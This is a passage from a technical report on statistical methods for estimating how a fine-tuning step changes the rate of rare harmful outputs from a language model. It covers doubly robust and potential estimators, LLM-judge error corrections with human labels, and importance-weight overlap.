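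The correction compares a single final outcome with a new prediction at every position. For a response that turns out to be harmful, a good outcome model might put the chance of harm at one in 100,000 after the first token, so the difference between outcome and prediction is almost 1. Near the end, when the harmful content has already been written, the prediction might be 0.9 and the difference 0.1. The correction therefore depends mostly on tokens chosen before the harm became predictable, while the direct part accounts for most of the effect of later tokens.

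The developer should not train the outcome model on the same responses that the correction uses. A flexible model could memorise which of them were harmful. Its predictions would then match the outcomes perfectly, the correction would be zero, and the doubly robust estimate would just be the direct estimate from an overfitted model. Cross-fitting avoids this. In the simplest version, which Rotnitzky and colleagues describe, the developer splits the data in two, trains on one half, calculates the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. Lai and Wager use five parts, each time training on four and scoring the fifth. All the data contribute to the estimate, but when the harm is rare, each outcome model has very few harmful examples to learn from. With five parts and ten harmful responses, each model trains on about eight of them, which leaves about two for the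 correction.

Lai and Wager prove that the usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is valid in large samples if the number of steps is fixed and the outcomes are bounded. The outcome model and the weights must also both approach the truth as the sample grows, and the product of their errors must shrink faster than 1/√n. Both errors can still be much larger than 1/√n. With 10,000 trajectories (complete records of one run each), 1/√n is 0.01, which is the product of two errors of 0.1.

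With exact weights the product is always zero, and cross-fitted intervals are valid in large samples even if the outcome model never becomes accurate. But how large the sample must be depends on how often the outcome occurs, because the proof relies on the average over responses following a bell curve, and that requires a good number of harmful responses.

### Simulations with a hidden state

Lai and Wager tested their estimator on simulated data, where they could calculate the true effect. In the first experiment, every trajectory has a hidden state that switches between two values. The analyst never sees this state, but it affects the rewards and later observations. Standard methods that assume the recorded state contains everything relevant to the future therefore fail. Actions are continuous numbers, and the intervention raises each one by a tiny amount.

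They used 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 trajectories, five or ten observed covariates at each step, and horizons of two to ten steps, and repeated each combination 1,000 times. Neural networks learned both the outcome model and the weights from the data. For comparison, the authors also ran the doubly robust estimator with the true weights. The results for 1,000 trajectories, ten covariates and ten steps were:

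| Estimator | Root mean squared error | Average error | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.96 | −5.87 | 0% |
| Weighted | 2.43 | −2.22 | 68% |
| Doubly robust | 0.88 | −0.18 | 93% |
| Doubly robust, true weights | 0.81 | −0.06 | 96% |

Almost all of the error in the direct and weighted estimates is bias. The doubly robust estimate uses the same flawed outcome model and estimated weights but has little bias, as the mixed-bias identity implies when neither is too inaccurate. Replacing the estimated weights with the true ones improves it only slightly.

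The weighted estimate would probably be more accurate for a language model than the table suggests. Most of its error in the table comes from bias, which true weights would eliminate. Lai and Wager did not test the estimate with true weights, though it is the natural alternative for a developer who can calculate them exactly.

The gap was narrower with 5,000 trajectories, where the root mean squared errors were 0.91 for the direct estimate, 0.75 for the weighted one and 0.38 for the doubly robust one. When the horizon was two steps, the direct and doubly robust estimates both had an error of 0.04, but only about a third of the direct estimate's intervals contained the true value, compared with 95% of the doubly robust ones. A developer needs a reliable interval as much as an accurate estimate to tell whether a change is real.

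Lai and Wager also extended the horizon to 30 steps, with 1,000 trajectories, five covariates and 200 repetitions. All the estimators' errors grew with the horizon, but the doubly robust estimate remained more accurate than the direct and weighted ones.

The second experiment simulates the shop whose customers judge today's price against prices they remember, with 5,000 customers and eight periods. Each customer has a hidden willingness to pay and a hidden reference price, which moves towards the prices they see. Raising the price tends to lose sales today but makes later prices look better. Over 500 repetitions, the direct estimate of the effect on revenue had a root mean squared error of 0.92, and its intervals contained the true effect 0% of the time. The weighted estimate had an error of 1.32 and coverage of 70%. The doubly robust estimate had an error of 0.41, or 0.37 with true weights,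 and coverage of 95% in both cases.

This time the weighted estimate had little bias but failed because of noise. The direct estimate varied much less, but it was heavily biased. Its standard errors were also far too small, averaging 0.010 when the estimates varied by about 0.39 from one repetition to the next. An analyst with a single dataset would have seen an estimate that looked very precise, with no sign that it was wrong.

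Both experiments support the theory, but their settings differ greatly from rare harms in text. The actions are continuous numbers rather than tokens, and the longest horizon is 30 steps rather than hundreds. Most importantly, the outcomes are common. Every trajectory in the first experiment yields a reward at every step, and purchases in the second are frequent enough to learn from, so neither experiment directly tests how the estimator behaves when nearly every outcome is zero.

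### Problems that remain with correct weights

Double robustness protects against bias from a wrong outcome model or wrong weights. It does not protect against a judge that mislabels outputs, because the outcome model and the correction both use the judge's labels. It also does not restore the cross terms that the derivative leaves out. Two other problems can arise even if the judge is perfect and the change is tiny.

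First, correct weights can be extreme. In medical studies, a patient who had a 1% chance of receiving a treatment, and received it, counts a hundred times, and so does any error in the outcome model's prediction for that patient. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation*, simulated studies of 500 patients in which the true effect was 1 and about a tenth of the patients received the treatment. When most patients had a reasonable chance of either option, the doubly robust estimate had a root mean squared error of 0.24. When many were almost certain to get one or the other, the error rose to 2.31, compared with 0.51 for the outcome model alone, even though both models were correctly specified.

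In theory, a correctly specified weight model protects the doubly robust estimator from bias in large samples, even when the outcome model is wrong. In these small samples, the estimator's error was 4.06, more than three times the 1.13 from the wrong outcome model alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that the method does not solve the problem of extreme weights and recommend checking for them before using it. A small fine-tuning step produces fewer extreme weights because most of its likelihood ratios are close to one.

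The second problem is that the outcome may almost never occur. The statistical literature offers little guidance on this because the "rare" outcomes it covers are not very rare. In *Which Regularized Propensity-Score and Doubly Robust Methods Are Best Calibrated*, Karim and Hu (2026) studied a "rare" outcome that affected 9.3% of people, so a sample of 4,500 contained about 420 cases. Even so, for four of the doubly robust methods they tested, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 92% of the time.

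*Targeted maximum likelihood estimation for longitudinal two-stage designs with outcome subsampling* (2026) shows that estimates can stop following a bell curve when there are few events. In simulated samples of 500 people with few deaths, a handful of people received extreme weights. One estimator's results were skewed, and another's fell into two clusters. With 1,000 people or more, the confidence intervals had close to their nominal coverage. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses, reaching similar accuracy would need far larger samples.

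To apply the one-word example at the rates that matter here, suppose the chance that an answer is harmful is one in 10,000 instead of one in ten, and everything else stays the same. The true change is now 0.05 per 10,000 responses. Suppose also that the outcome model and the weights are perfect. A sample of 10,000 responses contains 0.2 harmful ones on average, so about 82% of samples contain none. In a typical sample with none, the outcome model predicts 0.2 harmful responses, so the correction is −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05. This cancels the direct estimate of 0.05, so the final estimate is zero. If the sample contains one harmful response, the estimate is 0.25, which is five times the true change.

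These estimates are unbiased, but no single sample gives a useful one. A better or worse outcome model would make almost no difference to the samples without harm, because the changes to the direct estimate and the correction would almost cancel. Small random variations in the number of answers also push the estimate slightly above or below zero. If the developer were estimating the harm probability itself, the result could be negative. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) notes that doubly robust estimates of a probability can fall outside the range from 0 to 1 in this way.

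The confidence intervals are also unreliable. In a sample without harm, the calculated standard error is tiny because all the terms being averaged are tiny, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.01 per 10,000 and misses the true value of 0.05. Only samples with at least one harmful response have intervals wide enough to include the true value, so the nominal 95% interval contains it in about 18% of samples. The direct estimate alone would be exactly right in every sample, but only because this example assumes that someone already knows the true chance of harm.

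## What the outcome model is when the outcome is a text

Fine-tuning differs from most applications of doubly robust estimators because the developer knows the weights exactly. Lai and Wager had the true weights only in their simulations, where they used them as a benchmark they call "infeasible".

The outcome is different too. A doctor never learns what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment, but a developer can give the judge any text, even one that neither model has ever produced, and can compute its probability under both models. Every term in the formula for p′ − p can therefore be computed in principle, but there are too many to add up. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 500 tokens. The outcome model is a way to approximate this sum without computing every term, and the difficulty is finding one that is both accurate and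 quick to compute. This is easiest if we first assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

### Grading complete outputs

The obvious candidate is the judge itself. If we treat the whole response as a single action, q(x, y) is just h(x, y), and the judge predicts it perfectly. The correction term is then always zero, because the prediction always matches the outcome. What remains is the direct part, which for a given prompt x is

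$$\sum_y\big[\pi'(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)\big]\,h(x,y).$$

This is the definition of the change in harm for that prompt, so even a perfect outcome model hasn't made the change easier to estimate. The developer still has to estimate a sum over all possible responses by sampling. Sampling from both models gives the naive comparison, and sampling from π and reweighting gives ordinary importance sampling.

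In the earlier example where only the first word changed, the direct part was easy to compute because there were two options, answering and refusing. For longer texts, an outcome model has to break the problem into similarly manageable sums.

### The chance of harm partway through a response

We can compute such a sum exactly over the next token, because a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary each time it generates one. To average the chance of harm over these tokens, we also need to know how likely harm is after each one. For a given response, that chance might be one in 100,000 at the start, one in 100 once the model begins to comply with a dangerous request, and one in two when it has listed half the steps.

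Averaging in this way can remove noise that remained in the one-word example even with a perfect outcome model. In that example, the later words determined which answers were harmful, and the developer also knows the probabilities from which the model drew those words. Once the prompt is fixed, all the randomness in a text comes from the token draws, whereas in a medical study some of the randomness comes from the patient and no one can average it away.

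Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, built an estimator on this idea. They call it the potential estimator. A potential φ assigns a number to every prefix, and for our purposes the number is a guess at the chance that the finished response will be harmful. (The guess after adding token a to prefix s is the same thing as q̂(s, a).) When the response is complete, the true value h replaces the guess. With n responses sampled from π, the estimate of the harm probability for a prompt x is

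$$\hat p=\varphi(x)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_t\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid S_t)\,\varphi(S_t,a)-\varphi(S_t)\Big].$$

The bracket is the average change in the guess when the next token is added. Over one response, the guess starts at φ(x) and ends at h, so its changes add up to h − φ(x). The estimator replaces each change with its average over all possible next tokens. This leaves the expected total unchanged, so the estimate is right on average however bad the guesses are.

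If the guesses are exactly right, every bracket is zero, because a prefix with a 1% chance of harm may lead to safer or more dangerous prefixes, but their average chance of harm is still 1%. Every sample then gives the same estimate, φ(x), and the variance is zero. Exact guesses would require already knowing φ(x), which is the probability the developer wants to estimate. Still, the closer the guesses are to the true probabilities, the less noise remains.

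The earlier two-token harm shows how much difference the choice can make. Suppose all responses to the prompt are two tokens long. The dangerous first token has probability 0.001, the second then has probability 0.01, and p is 1 per 100,000. With 10,000 samples:

| Guess for unfinished responses | What the samples contribute | Standard error, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain sampling) | 1 in 100,000 contributes 1 | 3.2 |
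| Always zero | 1 in 1,000 contributes 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Exactly right | All contribute 0.00001 | 0 |

In the second row, the guess contains no information about danger. The estimator still averages over the last token, so any sample that reaches the dangerous prefix counts for 0.01, whether or not the harmful token follows. This averaging alone removes 99% of the variance, because in this example whether the output is harmful depends almost entirely on the last token.

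However, the sum over next tokens requires a guess for each of the 100,000 tokens at each position. If the guesses came from a judge that reads the text, one 500-token response would take 50 million judge calls. A developer could skip the unlikely tokens, but that might leave out the dangerous token in the example, which has a probability of 0.001.

The same method works for a change in harm. The forward form of Lai and Wager's theorem multiplies h by the sum of the response's score weights. This product is a number for each complete response, so it can replace h in the formula, with a potential that predicts the product. Re and colleagues used essentially this construction to estimate gradients of seven other quantities, such as the entropy (randomness) of the model's outputs, during a GPT-2 training run. It reduced the variance by 2% to 89%, but they did not try it on harm.

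### From phrase counts to readability scores

How much the method helps depends on where the potential comes from. Three of Re and colleagues' experiments cover the range:

| Quantity | Source of the potential | Median fall in variance |
|---|---|---|
| How often a phrase appears | Exact token probabilities | About 99%, at equal cost |
| Whether a watermark detector fires | A simple formula | 36% |
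| Whether a readability score falls in a given range | Learned from samples | 12% |

They took 7,647 phrases of one to six words from English texts and estimated how often GPT-2 writes each one. At every position in a sampled text, they multiplied the probabilities of the phrase's tokens to get the probability that the phrase would come next. This works even if the text doesn't contain the phrase. None of the phrases of seven or more tokens appeared in four million ordinary samples, but the potential estimator produced an estimate for each of them from 4,000 samples.

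The gain was largest for rare phrases. For those with a frequency between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, the estimator typically needed 0.15% of the computation that plain sampling would have needed for the same precision, compared with 71% for the most common phrases. These two figures cover only the 2,831 phrases common enough for the researchers to estimate their frequency reliably. The 99% in the table covers the 3,700 phrases for which they could measure the fall in variance well enough.

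This would nearly solve the problem if the harm were writing one particular string, such as a leaked password. But most harms can be worded in too many ways to list in advance.

The outcome in the watermark experiment is more like harm because it depends on the whole text. The watermarking software marks part of the vocabulary as "green" at each step and makes green tokens slightly more likely. A detector later counts the green tokens and fires if there are enough. Re and colleagues estimated the chance that it would fire from the number of green tokens so far, assuming that each remaining token would be green with the same fixed probability. For a typical prompt and setting, 2,560 samples with this estimate gave the same precision as 4,000 without it. Averaging over just the last token worked very well in the two-token example, but here it removed less than 3% of the variance because one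 token in a long text rarely decides whether the detector fires.

The third experiment had no formula for the potential, so it had to be learned. A small model wrote 100-token continuations of a story, and the aim was to estimate how often their readability score fell into each of 80 narrow ranges, some of them very rare. The 6.68 million samples came from an existing rare-event sampler designed to favor unusual scores. The learned potentials reduced its variance by a median of 12%, equivalent to adding about 900,000 samples. Averaging over the last token gave most of this reduction, 8%, without any learning. In the rarest ranges, the variance was too noisy for a reliable comparison.

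Harm as a judge defines it is most like the third case. It depends on the whole text and no formula predicts it, so the 12% is a better guide than the 99%. Even the 12% may be optimistic, because the meaning of a half-finished answer is harder to track as the text grows than the counts of characters, words and sentences that make up a readability score.

### Learning from a handful of harmful responses

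When harm is rare, the parts of the outcome model that matter most are also the hardest to learn. Suppose every harmful response contains a recognisable warning sign, such as the model agreeing to help with a dangerous request. The sign appears in one response in 1,000, and 1% of the responses with the sign are harmful, so p is again 1 per 100,000. An outcome model that has learned this relationship perfectly removes only about 1% of the variance.

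The variance of h is about p, or 0.00001. The part due to whether the sign appears is about 0.001 × 0.01² = 0.0000001, a hundredth of the total. The other 99% arises after the sign, when the 1% chance of harm becomes either zero or one. More generally, if the outcome model can identify prefixes where the chance of harm has reached b, but can't predict the outcome any more precisely, it removes roughly a fraction b of the variance, so removing half requires identifying prefixes where the chance of harm is about 50%.

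Such prefixes are almost as rare as harm itself. If 1 response in 100,000 is harmful and harm follows these prefixes half the time, they can occur in at most 2 responses per 100,000. A million samples would contain about ten harmful responses and perhaps another ten that came close. If the harmful ones concern a few unrelated topics, the outcome model will learn little about the next harmful response, which may be on a different topic.

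A badly learned potential can also add noise. If its prediction wrongly rises from zero to 1% on a harmless phrase found in one response in 100, the variance increases by about 10%. Re and colleagues guard against this by multiplying the potential's whole contribution by a coefficient, so that a coefficient of zero restores the original estimate. With the best coefficient, the variance is never higher than without the potential, but the developer has to estimate that coefficient from the same few harmful responses.

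The natural way to get more harmful examples is to sample from a proposal g that produces harm more often. Each sample then needs an importance weight, π/g, so even a perfect potential contributes p times this weight instead of p itself. Re and colleagues prove that the variance is zero only if g equals π.

The three-output example from the start of the report shows the effect. Its proposal g gave harmful answers half the time, and 10,000 samples from it estimated p with an error of 1%. Applying a perfect potential in full would raise the error to 1.3%, because the weights of the harmless samples, which did not matter before, would now add noise. With the best coefficient, about 0.42, the error falls to 0.4%. This works because the ordinary estimate and the one with the full potential tend to err in opposite directions. When too many of the samples are harmful, the first is pushed up and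 the second down. An outcome model is therefore still useful with a good proposal, but the developer has to scale it by a suitable coefficient.

### False alarms that look like harm

Suppose the judge is no longer perfect and again flags one harmless response in 1,000, while still catching every harmful one. With true harm at 1 per 100,000, it flags 101 responses per 100,000. The flag count alone cannot distinguish a fine-tuning step that doubles the rate of harm from one that leaves it unchanged and raises the false-alarm rate by 1%, from 0.100% to 0.101%, because both raise the count to 102.

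This judge is excellent by the usual standards, but most of its flags are wrong when harm is very rare. *Youden's J*, a common summary of a test's quality, is the share of harmful cases the test catches plus the share of harmless cases it clears, minus one. A perfect test scores 1, and this judge scores 0.999. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict unethical behaviour, discusses the problem with rare cases under its traditional name, the base-rate fallacy. It scores detectors as they would perform if 8% of cases were positive, a figure based on the share of malicious queries in real use. At that rate, 99% of our judge's flags would be correct, but at 1 per 100,000 only 1% are.

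Reweighting does not correct the judge's errors, even when the weights are exact. If a developer samples from π and applies the score weights to the judge's flags, the result accurately estimates the change in the *flag rate*. When a step makes harmless but suspicious-looking texts more common, their weights rise, and so does the estimate.

The false-alarm rate could shift by 1% in two ways. One is that the judge changes, since many judges are commercial models that their providers update without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes keeping a fixed set of texts with human labels and regularly having the judge score them again. Because the texts stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the judge. This method detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in 60 out of 60 runs. A developer who controls the judge can avoid the problem by using the same version before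 and after the fine-tuning step.

The model's writing can also change while the judge stays the same. Li's fixed texts don't help here, because the new model wrote none of them. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested style by having a language model rewrite responses as lists, news reports or stories. The rewriting barely changed human verdicts, but the storytelling style raised one judge's false-alarm rate by six percentage points. That is 6,000 times the shift that would look like a doubling of harm in the example.

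Judges can also perform differently on different models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a widely used judge correctly classified 45% of one model's responses to plain harmful requests and 58% of another's. These were hard cases, because another judge had already flagged them all as harmful. A small fine-tuning step should change a model's writing much less than a deliberate rewrite or a switch to another model. But for a harm this rare, even a thousandth of the effect in *Know Thy Judge* would be too large.

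### Human labels as the correction term

The standard remedy is to have people check some of the judge's verdicts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this a general form. The judge labels a large sample of n responses and people label a smaller random sample of m. If j is the judge's verdict and h is now the human one, the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}j_i+\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}(h_k-j_k).$$

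Like a doubly robust estimator, this method predicts the outcome for every response, then adds a correction based on the responses whose true outcome is known. The judge is the outcome model and the human label is the outcome. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the link to missing data explicit by treating the responses that no one has checked like survey questions that people left blank. Because people check a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the judge is.

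This can save a lot of human work when the outcome is common, but when it is rare, using the judge can make the estimate noisier than leaving it out. In Chen and colleagues' variance formula, the noise in the correction depends on how often the judge and the human disagree, which in our example is once in 1,000 responses. If the developer ignored the judge and counted the harmful responses in the human sample, the noise would depend on how often harm occurs, which is once in 100,000. Adding the judge therefore makes the variance about 100 times larger.

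*PPI++*, a 2023 refinement by Angelopoulos and others, fixes this by giving the judge's verdicts an adjustable weight. In the example, the best weight is about 0.01, and using the judge then reduces the number of human labels needed by 1%. The reduction is small for the same reason as with the warning sign. A flagged output has a 1% chance of being truly harmful, so knowing whether an output is flagged removes 1% of the variance. Estimating p to within 20% would still take about 2.5 million human labels.

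The developer can do much better by having reviewers check every response that the judge flags instead of a random sample. This removes the false alarms. It also reduces the number of responses needed to detect a rise from 1.0 to 1.2 per 100,000 from about 4 billion per version to 43 million, the number needed with a perfect judge. The judge flags about 43,500 of those in each version, so reviewers have to read about 87,000 responses, which is a lot of work but possible.

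Measuring the judge's error rates only on the old model's responses reduces the labeling needed, but using those rates to correct its results for both models can give badly wrong estimates. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions, using judges that graded one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a confident estimate that the better model was worse. With a harm as rare as ours, even a small difference in the judge's error rates between the models matters. If its false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, a relative change of 1% in that rate is enough to look like a doubling of the harm, and reviewers would need to label about ten million harmless responses to measure the rate that precisely.

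Exact weights offer a safer way to reuse labels. A human verdict on a text stays the same whichever model wrote it. The fine-tuning step changes only how often each text appears, and the developer knows that change exactly. Reviewers can therefore label flagged responses from π once, and the developer can reweight those labels to estimate the harm under π′. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) presents the prediction-powered and doubly robust formulas side by side. They differ only in that the doubly robust formula multiplies each human correction by the likelihood ratio. Without that factor, labels from the old model give a biased estimate for the new one unless the judge's average error is the same for both.

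Outside auditors often see a model's text but not its token probabilities, so they cannot calculate the ratios. Xiang and colleagues propose giving more weight to old responses that are close in meaning to the new model's responses. These weights are approximate, so the quality of the outcome model again affects bias as well as noise.

### Harms that the judge misses

Checking flagged responses doesn't reveal the harmful responses that the judge missed. To find those, people have to read responses that appear safe, nearly all of which are safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected 6,642 human labels, all for responses that a judge had flagged, because labelling the rest would have been "prohibitively inefficient". The paper could therefore measure how often the judge's flags were wrong, but not how much harm the judge had missed. Its setting was also far more favourable than ours, because it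 attacked the models to provoke harmful answers.

If the judge misses the same share of harmful responses before and after the step, the developer will underestimate the harm by the same proportion both times, and the relative change will still be right. But the share may change with the style of the responses. When *Know Thy Judge* rewrote responses as stories, the miss rates of three judges rose by 12, 20 and 24 percentage points. If a fine-tuning step gave a model a more narrative style and the judge's miss rate went from 10% to 34%, the number of confirmed harms would fall by about 27%, even if the model were just as dangerous as before.

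With harm at 1 per 100,000 responses and a miss rate of 10%, one unflagged response in a million is harmful. To detect a rise in the miss rate to 34% directly, with the usual 80% power, people would have to read about 6 million unflagged responses from each version.

Reviewers could focus on responses that the judge scored as borderline or that a second judge flagged. This would find some of the missed harms, but not those that all the judges rate as safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that for several kinds of harmful request, a panel of four judges was almost unanimous and consistently wrong, which suggests that safety judges make some of the same mistakes.

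Another option is to assume limits on the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into the estimate, which reduces the variance when human labels are scarce but adds a small bias. For rare harms, the limits would have to be very tight. If a developer knows only that the miss rate is between 10% and 34%, both before and after the step, and the number of confirmed harms stays the same, the true number could have risen by as much as 36% or fallen by as much as 27%.

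## Overlap: why similar policies are easier to compare

Comparing two models is noisy even with perfect labels, because the outputs in a sample are drawn at random. A developer can remove more of this noise when the two policies have more overlap, the degree to which they give probability to the same outputs.

We can measure overlap by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and adding up the results. In the earlier example with a refusal, a harmless answer and a harmful answer, this gives an overlap of 0.89 + 0.099 + 0.001 = 0.99, or 99%. The naive comparison doesn't use this overlap, because it counts harmful outputs from each version separately.

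### Effective sample size

Poor overlap produces uneven weights, and uneven weights waste data. The usual measure of the waste is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones at hand:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Ten responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one response has a weight of 91 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is only 1.2, because the estimate depends almost entirely on one response.

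When a developer samples from π and weights each response by the likelihood ratio π′/π, the weights average 1 and their squares average 1 + χ², where χ² is the chi-square divergence, the sum of (π′ − π)²/π over all outputs. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues, 2026) notes the second result for single tokens. The effective sample size of n responses is therefore about n/(1 + χ²). In the example, χ² is 0.0011, so 10,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 9,989.

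The same squared difference determines the noise in the estimated change. If each harmful response from π gets the weight π′/π − 1, the variance of the estimate for one prompt is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_y\frac{\big(\pi'(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)\big)^2}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,h(x,y).$$

The true change in the example is 2 harmful responses per 10,000. With 10,000 responses from π, this estimate has a standard error of 0.6 per 10,000. The naive comparison needs 10,000 responses from each version and has a standard error of 4.7 per 10,000, more than twice the true change.

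### Why agreement adds only noise

Websites often compare two versions of a product with an A/B test, which sends some users to one version and the rest to the other. In *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation*, Jeunen (2026) observes that when both versions would make the same choice, the outcome adds noise but no information about the difference between them. An ordinary A/B test still gives that outcome full weight.

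Jeunen's remedy is to pool the data and treat them as samples from a mixture of the two policies. If a share r of the traffic goes to π′, the mixture gives output y the probability rπ′ + (1 − r)π, and the weight for that output is

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi'(y\mid x)-\pi(y\mid x)}{r\,\pi'(y\mid x)+(1-r)\,\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

The average of w × h over the pooled responses estimates p′ − p. With an even split, the weights in the example are:

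| Output | π | π′ | Weight in an A/B test | Jeunen's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.900 | 0.8900 | +2 or −2 | −0.011 |
| Harmless answer | 0.099 | 0.1088 | +2 or −2 | 0.094 |
| Harmful answer | 0.001 | 0.0012 | +2 or −2 | 0.182 |

In the A/B test, a harmful answer counts +2 if it came from π′ and −2 if it came from π. On average, 12 of every 22 harmful answers in the pooled data come from π′ and 10 from π, so the average weight is (24 − 20)/22 ≈ 0.182. Jeunen's weight is exactly this average. Replacing a weight that depends on a coin flip with its average for that output cannot add variance.

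Jeunen proves this by comparing squared weights. For any output, the average squared weight in the A/B test exceeds the square of the new weight by

$$\frac{\pi\,\pi'}{r(1-r)\,\big(r\pi'+(1-r)\pi\big)^2}.$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if one of the policies never produces the output. The new estimate's variance is therefore never higher than the A/B test's, and it is lower whenever the policies share outputs whose outcomes are noisy. Strictly, the theorem applies after we subtract a well-chosen constant, called a baseline, from every outcome. For rare harms, the baseline hardly matters because almost every outcome is already zero. In the example, the baseline lowers the variance by about 3%.

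We can apply this to the harm probabilities from the start. If the step makes every harmful output more likely by the same factor and the judge is perfect, the usual test with 80% power needs this many responses from both versions together:

| Harm per 100,000 | A/B test | Jeunen's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 1.0 to 1.2 | 86 million | 710,000 |
| Rises from 1.0 to 1.1 | 330 million | 750,000 |

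With Jeunen's weights, halving the size of the fine-tuning step barely changes the number of samples needed to detect its effect, because the standard error shrinks along with the effect. A developer could therefore monitor a training run in small steps without needing many more samples for each comparison.

These figures are optimistic. The 710,000 responses would contain only about eight harmful ones, so the relative error would be large and a test that assumes a normal distribution would be unreliable. The gain is also smaller if the fine-tuning step makes some harmful outputs more likely and others less likely, because overlap on harmful outputs can be poor even when overall overlap is excellent.

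Sampling from the mixture with an even split also keeps the weights between −2 and 2, however much the policies differ. The mixture includes outputs that only π′ can produce, such as those containing tokens that truncation excluded before the fine-tuning step.

### Outcome models and traffic splits

Jeunen also gives a doubly robust version of the method and proves that its variance is never higher than that of an A/B test that uses the same outcome model. The theorem holds for any outcome model, but using one isn't necessarily better than using none, because a bad model can add noise to both estimators. For text, the direct part of the estimate is also hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response.

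All of Jeunen's evidence comes from simulations. One had 5,000 users and between 10 and 5,000 possible actions. It compared a policy that chose at random with one that favoured better actions to a varying degree. Over 1,000 repetitions, the new estimator had a lower error than the A/B test for every number of actions. Its error approached zero as the two policies became identical.

Another simulation compared a cautious policy, which chose one safe action 95% of the time, with an exploratory policy, which spread half its probability over 100 actions. Sending 81% of the traffic to the exploratory policy reduced the variance by 18% compared with an even split, because that policy produced more of the outputs on which the two differed. After a small fine-tuning step, the two versions of the model are so similar that the split should matter much less.

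Jeunen also changed how the outcome model is trained. Ordinary training gives every example equal weight, so a simple model mostly fits the common cases. Jeunen weighted each example by w², which makes the model fit best where the policies differ. In a simulation where most users were unpredictable and the new policy targeted a small, more predictable group, this reduced the variance by 8% compared with the ordinary doubly robust estimator and by 75% compared with using no outcome model. The same weighting could help with rare harms, because a limited outcome model would no longer use most of its capacity on harmless text that fine-tuning didn't affect. The model would still need harmful examples to learn from.

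The last simulation shows that variance can become a problem when outputs have many parts. The policies ranked 25 items out of 100, and the estimator added up a separate weight for each of the 25 positions. This worked very well for similar policies. As the policies diverged, the estimator's variance rose above that of the A/B test, and Jeunen had to subtract a separate baseline at each position to bring it back down.

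### The effect of length

A response of 1,000 tokens involves 1,000 choices, and small differences in each can leave the two policies with little overlap on whole responses. If the token ratios vary independently, *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* shows that the variance of the full likelihood ratio is

$$\prod_t(1+v_t)-1,$$

where vₜ is the variance of the ratio at position t. The score weights H used in the marginal effect add up instead of multiplying. Each H averages zero whatever tokens came before it, so the variance of their sum is simply the sum of their variances. For 1,000 tokens:

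| Typical change per token | Variance of each ratio | Variance of the full ratio | Variance of the summed weights | Effective size of a million responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.105 | 0.1 | 905,000 |
| 3.2% | 0.001 | 1.7 | 1 | 368,000 |
| 10% | 0.01 | about 21,000 | 10 | 48 |

The last column is for weighting by the full ratio. At 10% per token, a million responses weighted this way give only as much information as 48, while the summed weights still have modest variance.

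At 1% per token, however, the two methods perform almost equally well. The derivative has a large advantage only when the cross terms are large, because the advantage comes from omitting them. In the last row, it gives a fairly precise estimate of a quantity that may be far from p′ − p.

Lai and Wager show that, without discounting, the variance of their estimator grows no faster than the cube of the number of steps, provided that the score weights stay within a fixed bound. For policy changes that are not infinitesimal, the variance generally grows exponentially with the number of steps unless the statistician makes strong assumptions, such as that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the future.

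The cube allows for outcomes that accumulate at every step, such as a shop's daily revenue. A response gets a single verdict of 0 or 1, so its total outcome doesn't grow with length. With exact weights, the variance of the weighted estimate therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of tokens, as in the table.

Text length affects Jeunen's estimator differently. Its weights stay between −2 and +2, which limits the variance, but longer texts can push them towards those extremes, which are the weights of an ordinary A/B test. If the logarithm of the full ratio follows a bell curve and the outcome is unrelated to the weights, a change of 10% per token over 1,000 tokens leaves an advantage over the A/B test of only about 17%. Jeunen also warns that multiplying token probabilities to get the probability of a whole text may be numerically unstable. Adding their logarithms instead avoids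 tiny products, but small errors at each token still accumulate.

Training can become unstable when the effective sample size falls. To save time, developers often let one copy of a model generate responses while another learns from them, so the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with responses up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed, and then the model's accuracy dropped sharply. When they made the updates smaller as the effective sample size fell, and also used a baseline designed to reduce variance, training remained stable even with responses 128 updates old.

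Huang and colleagues calculated the effective sample size from whole responses. Fakoor and colleagues calculate it from individual tokens, which suits their training method because the result doesn't fall as responses get longer. For measuring harm, the token version can be badly misleading. In the table's last row, it would be 99%, while the effective sample size for whole responses is about 0.005%.

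### When a few weights dominate

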